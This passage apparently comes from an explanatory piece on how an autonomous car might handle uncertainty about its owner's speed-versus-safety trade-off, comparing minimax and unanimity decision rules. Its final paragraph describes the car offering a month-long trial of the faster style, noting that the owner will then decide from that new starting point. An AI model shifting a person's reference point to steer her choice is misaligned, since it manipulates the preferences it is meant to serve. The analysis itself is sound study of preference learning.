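| 7.5 units of speed and 5 of safety | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The mixture has the smallest worst-case loss, but it is never the best design. How much it adds to the average loss depends on what other information the car has. At even odds, all three designs lose 2.5 units on average, so the mixture avoids the larger loss without increasing the average loss. If answers from both sides have raised the probability of equal weights to 92%, the speed design loses only 0.4 units on average, while the mixture still loses 2.5. The rule ignores probabilities because it assumes that the learner has only a list of possible rewards.

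The guarantee also fails if the true reward isn't in the set. Allowing for a λ of up to 4 protects more owners, but raises the smallest possible worst-case loss from 2.5 to 3.3. If that is more than the designer can accept, the paper advises collecting more feedback or settling for a weaker guarantee.

A stricter rule would let the car change its driving style only when every hypothesis counts the change as an improvement. Starting from the safer style, it would switch only if it gained more than 2 units of speed for each unit of safety lost. Starting from the faster style, it would switch only if it lost less than 1 unit of speed for each unit of safety gained. At exchange rates between 1 and 2, it would keep its current style, so it would behave as if it were loss averse even if its owner was not.

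Starting from the safer style, this car refuses the same trades as the earlier car, which was nearly certain that its owner counted safety double. But its model includes the fact that the refusal depends on an unsettled question, which gives it a reason to offer her the faster style for a month, with the option of switching back. If she accepts, she will make her decision at the end of the month with the faster style as her starting point.
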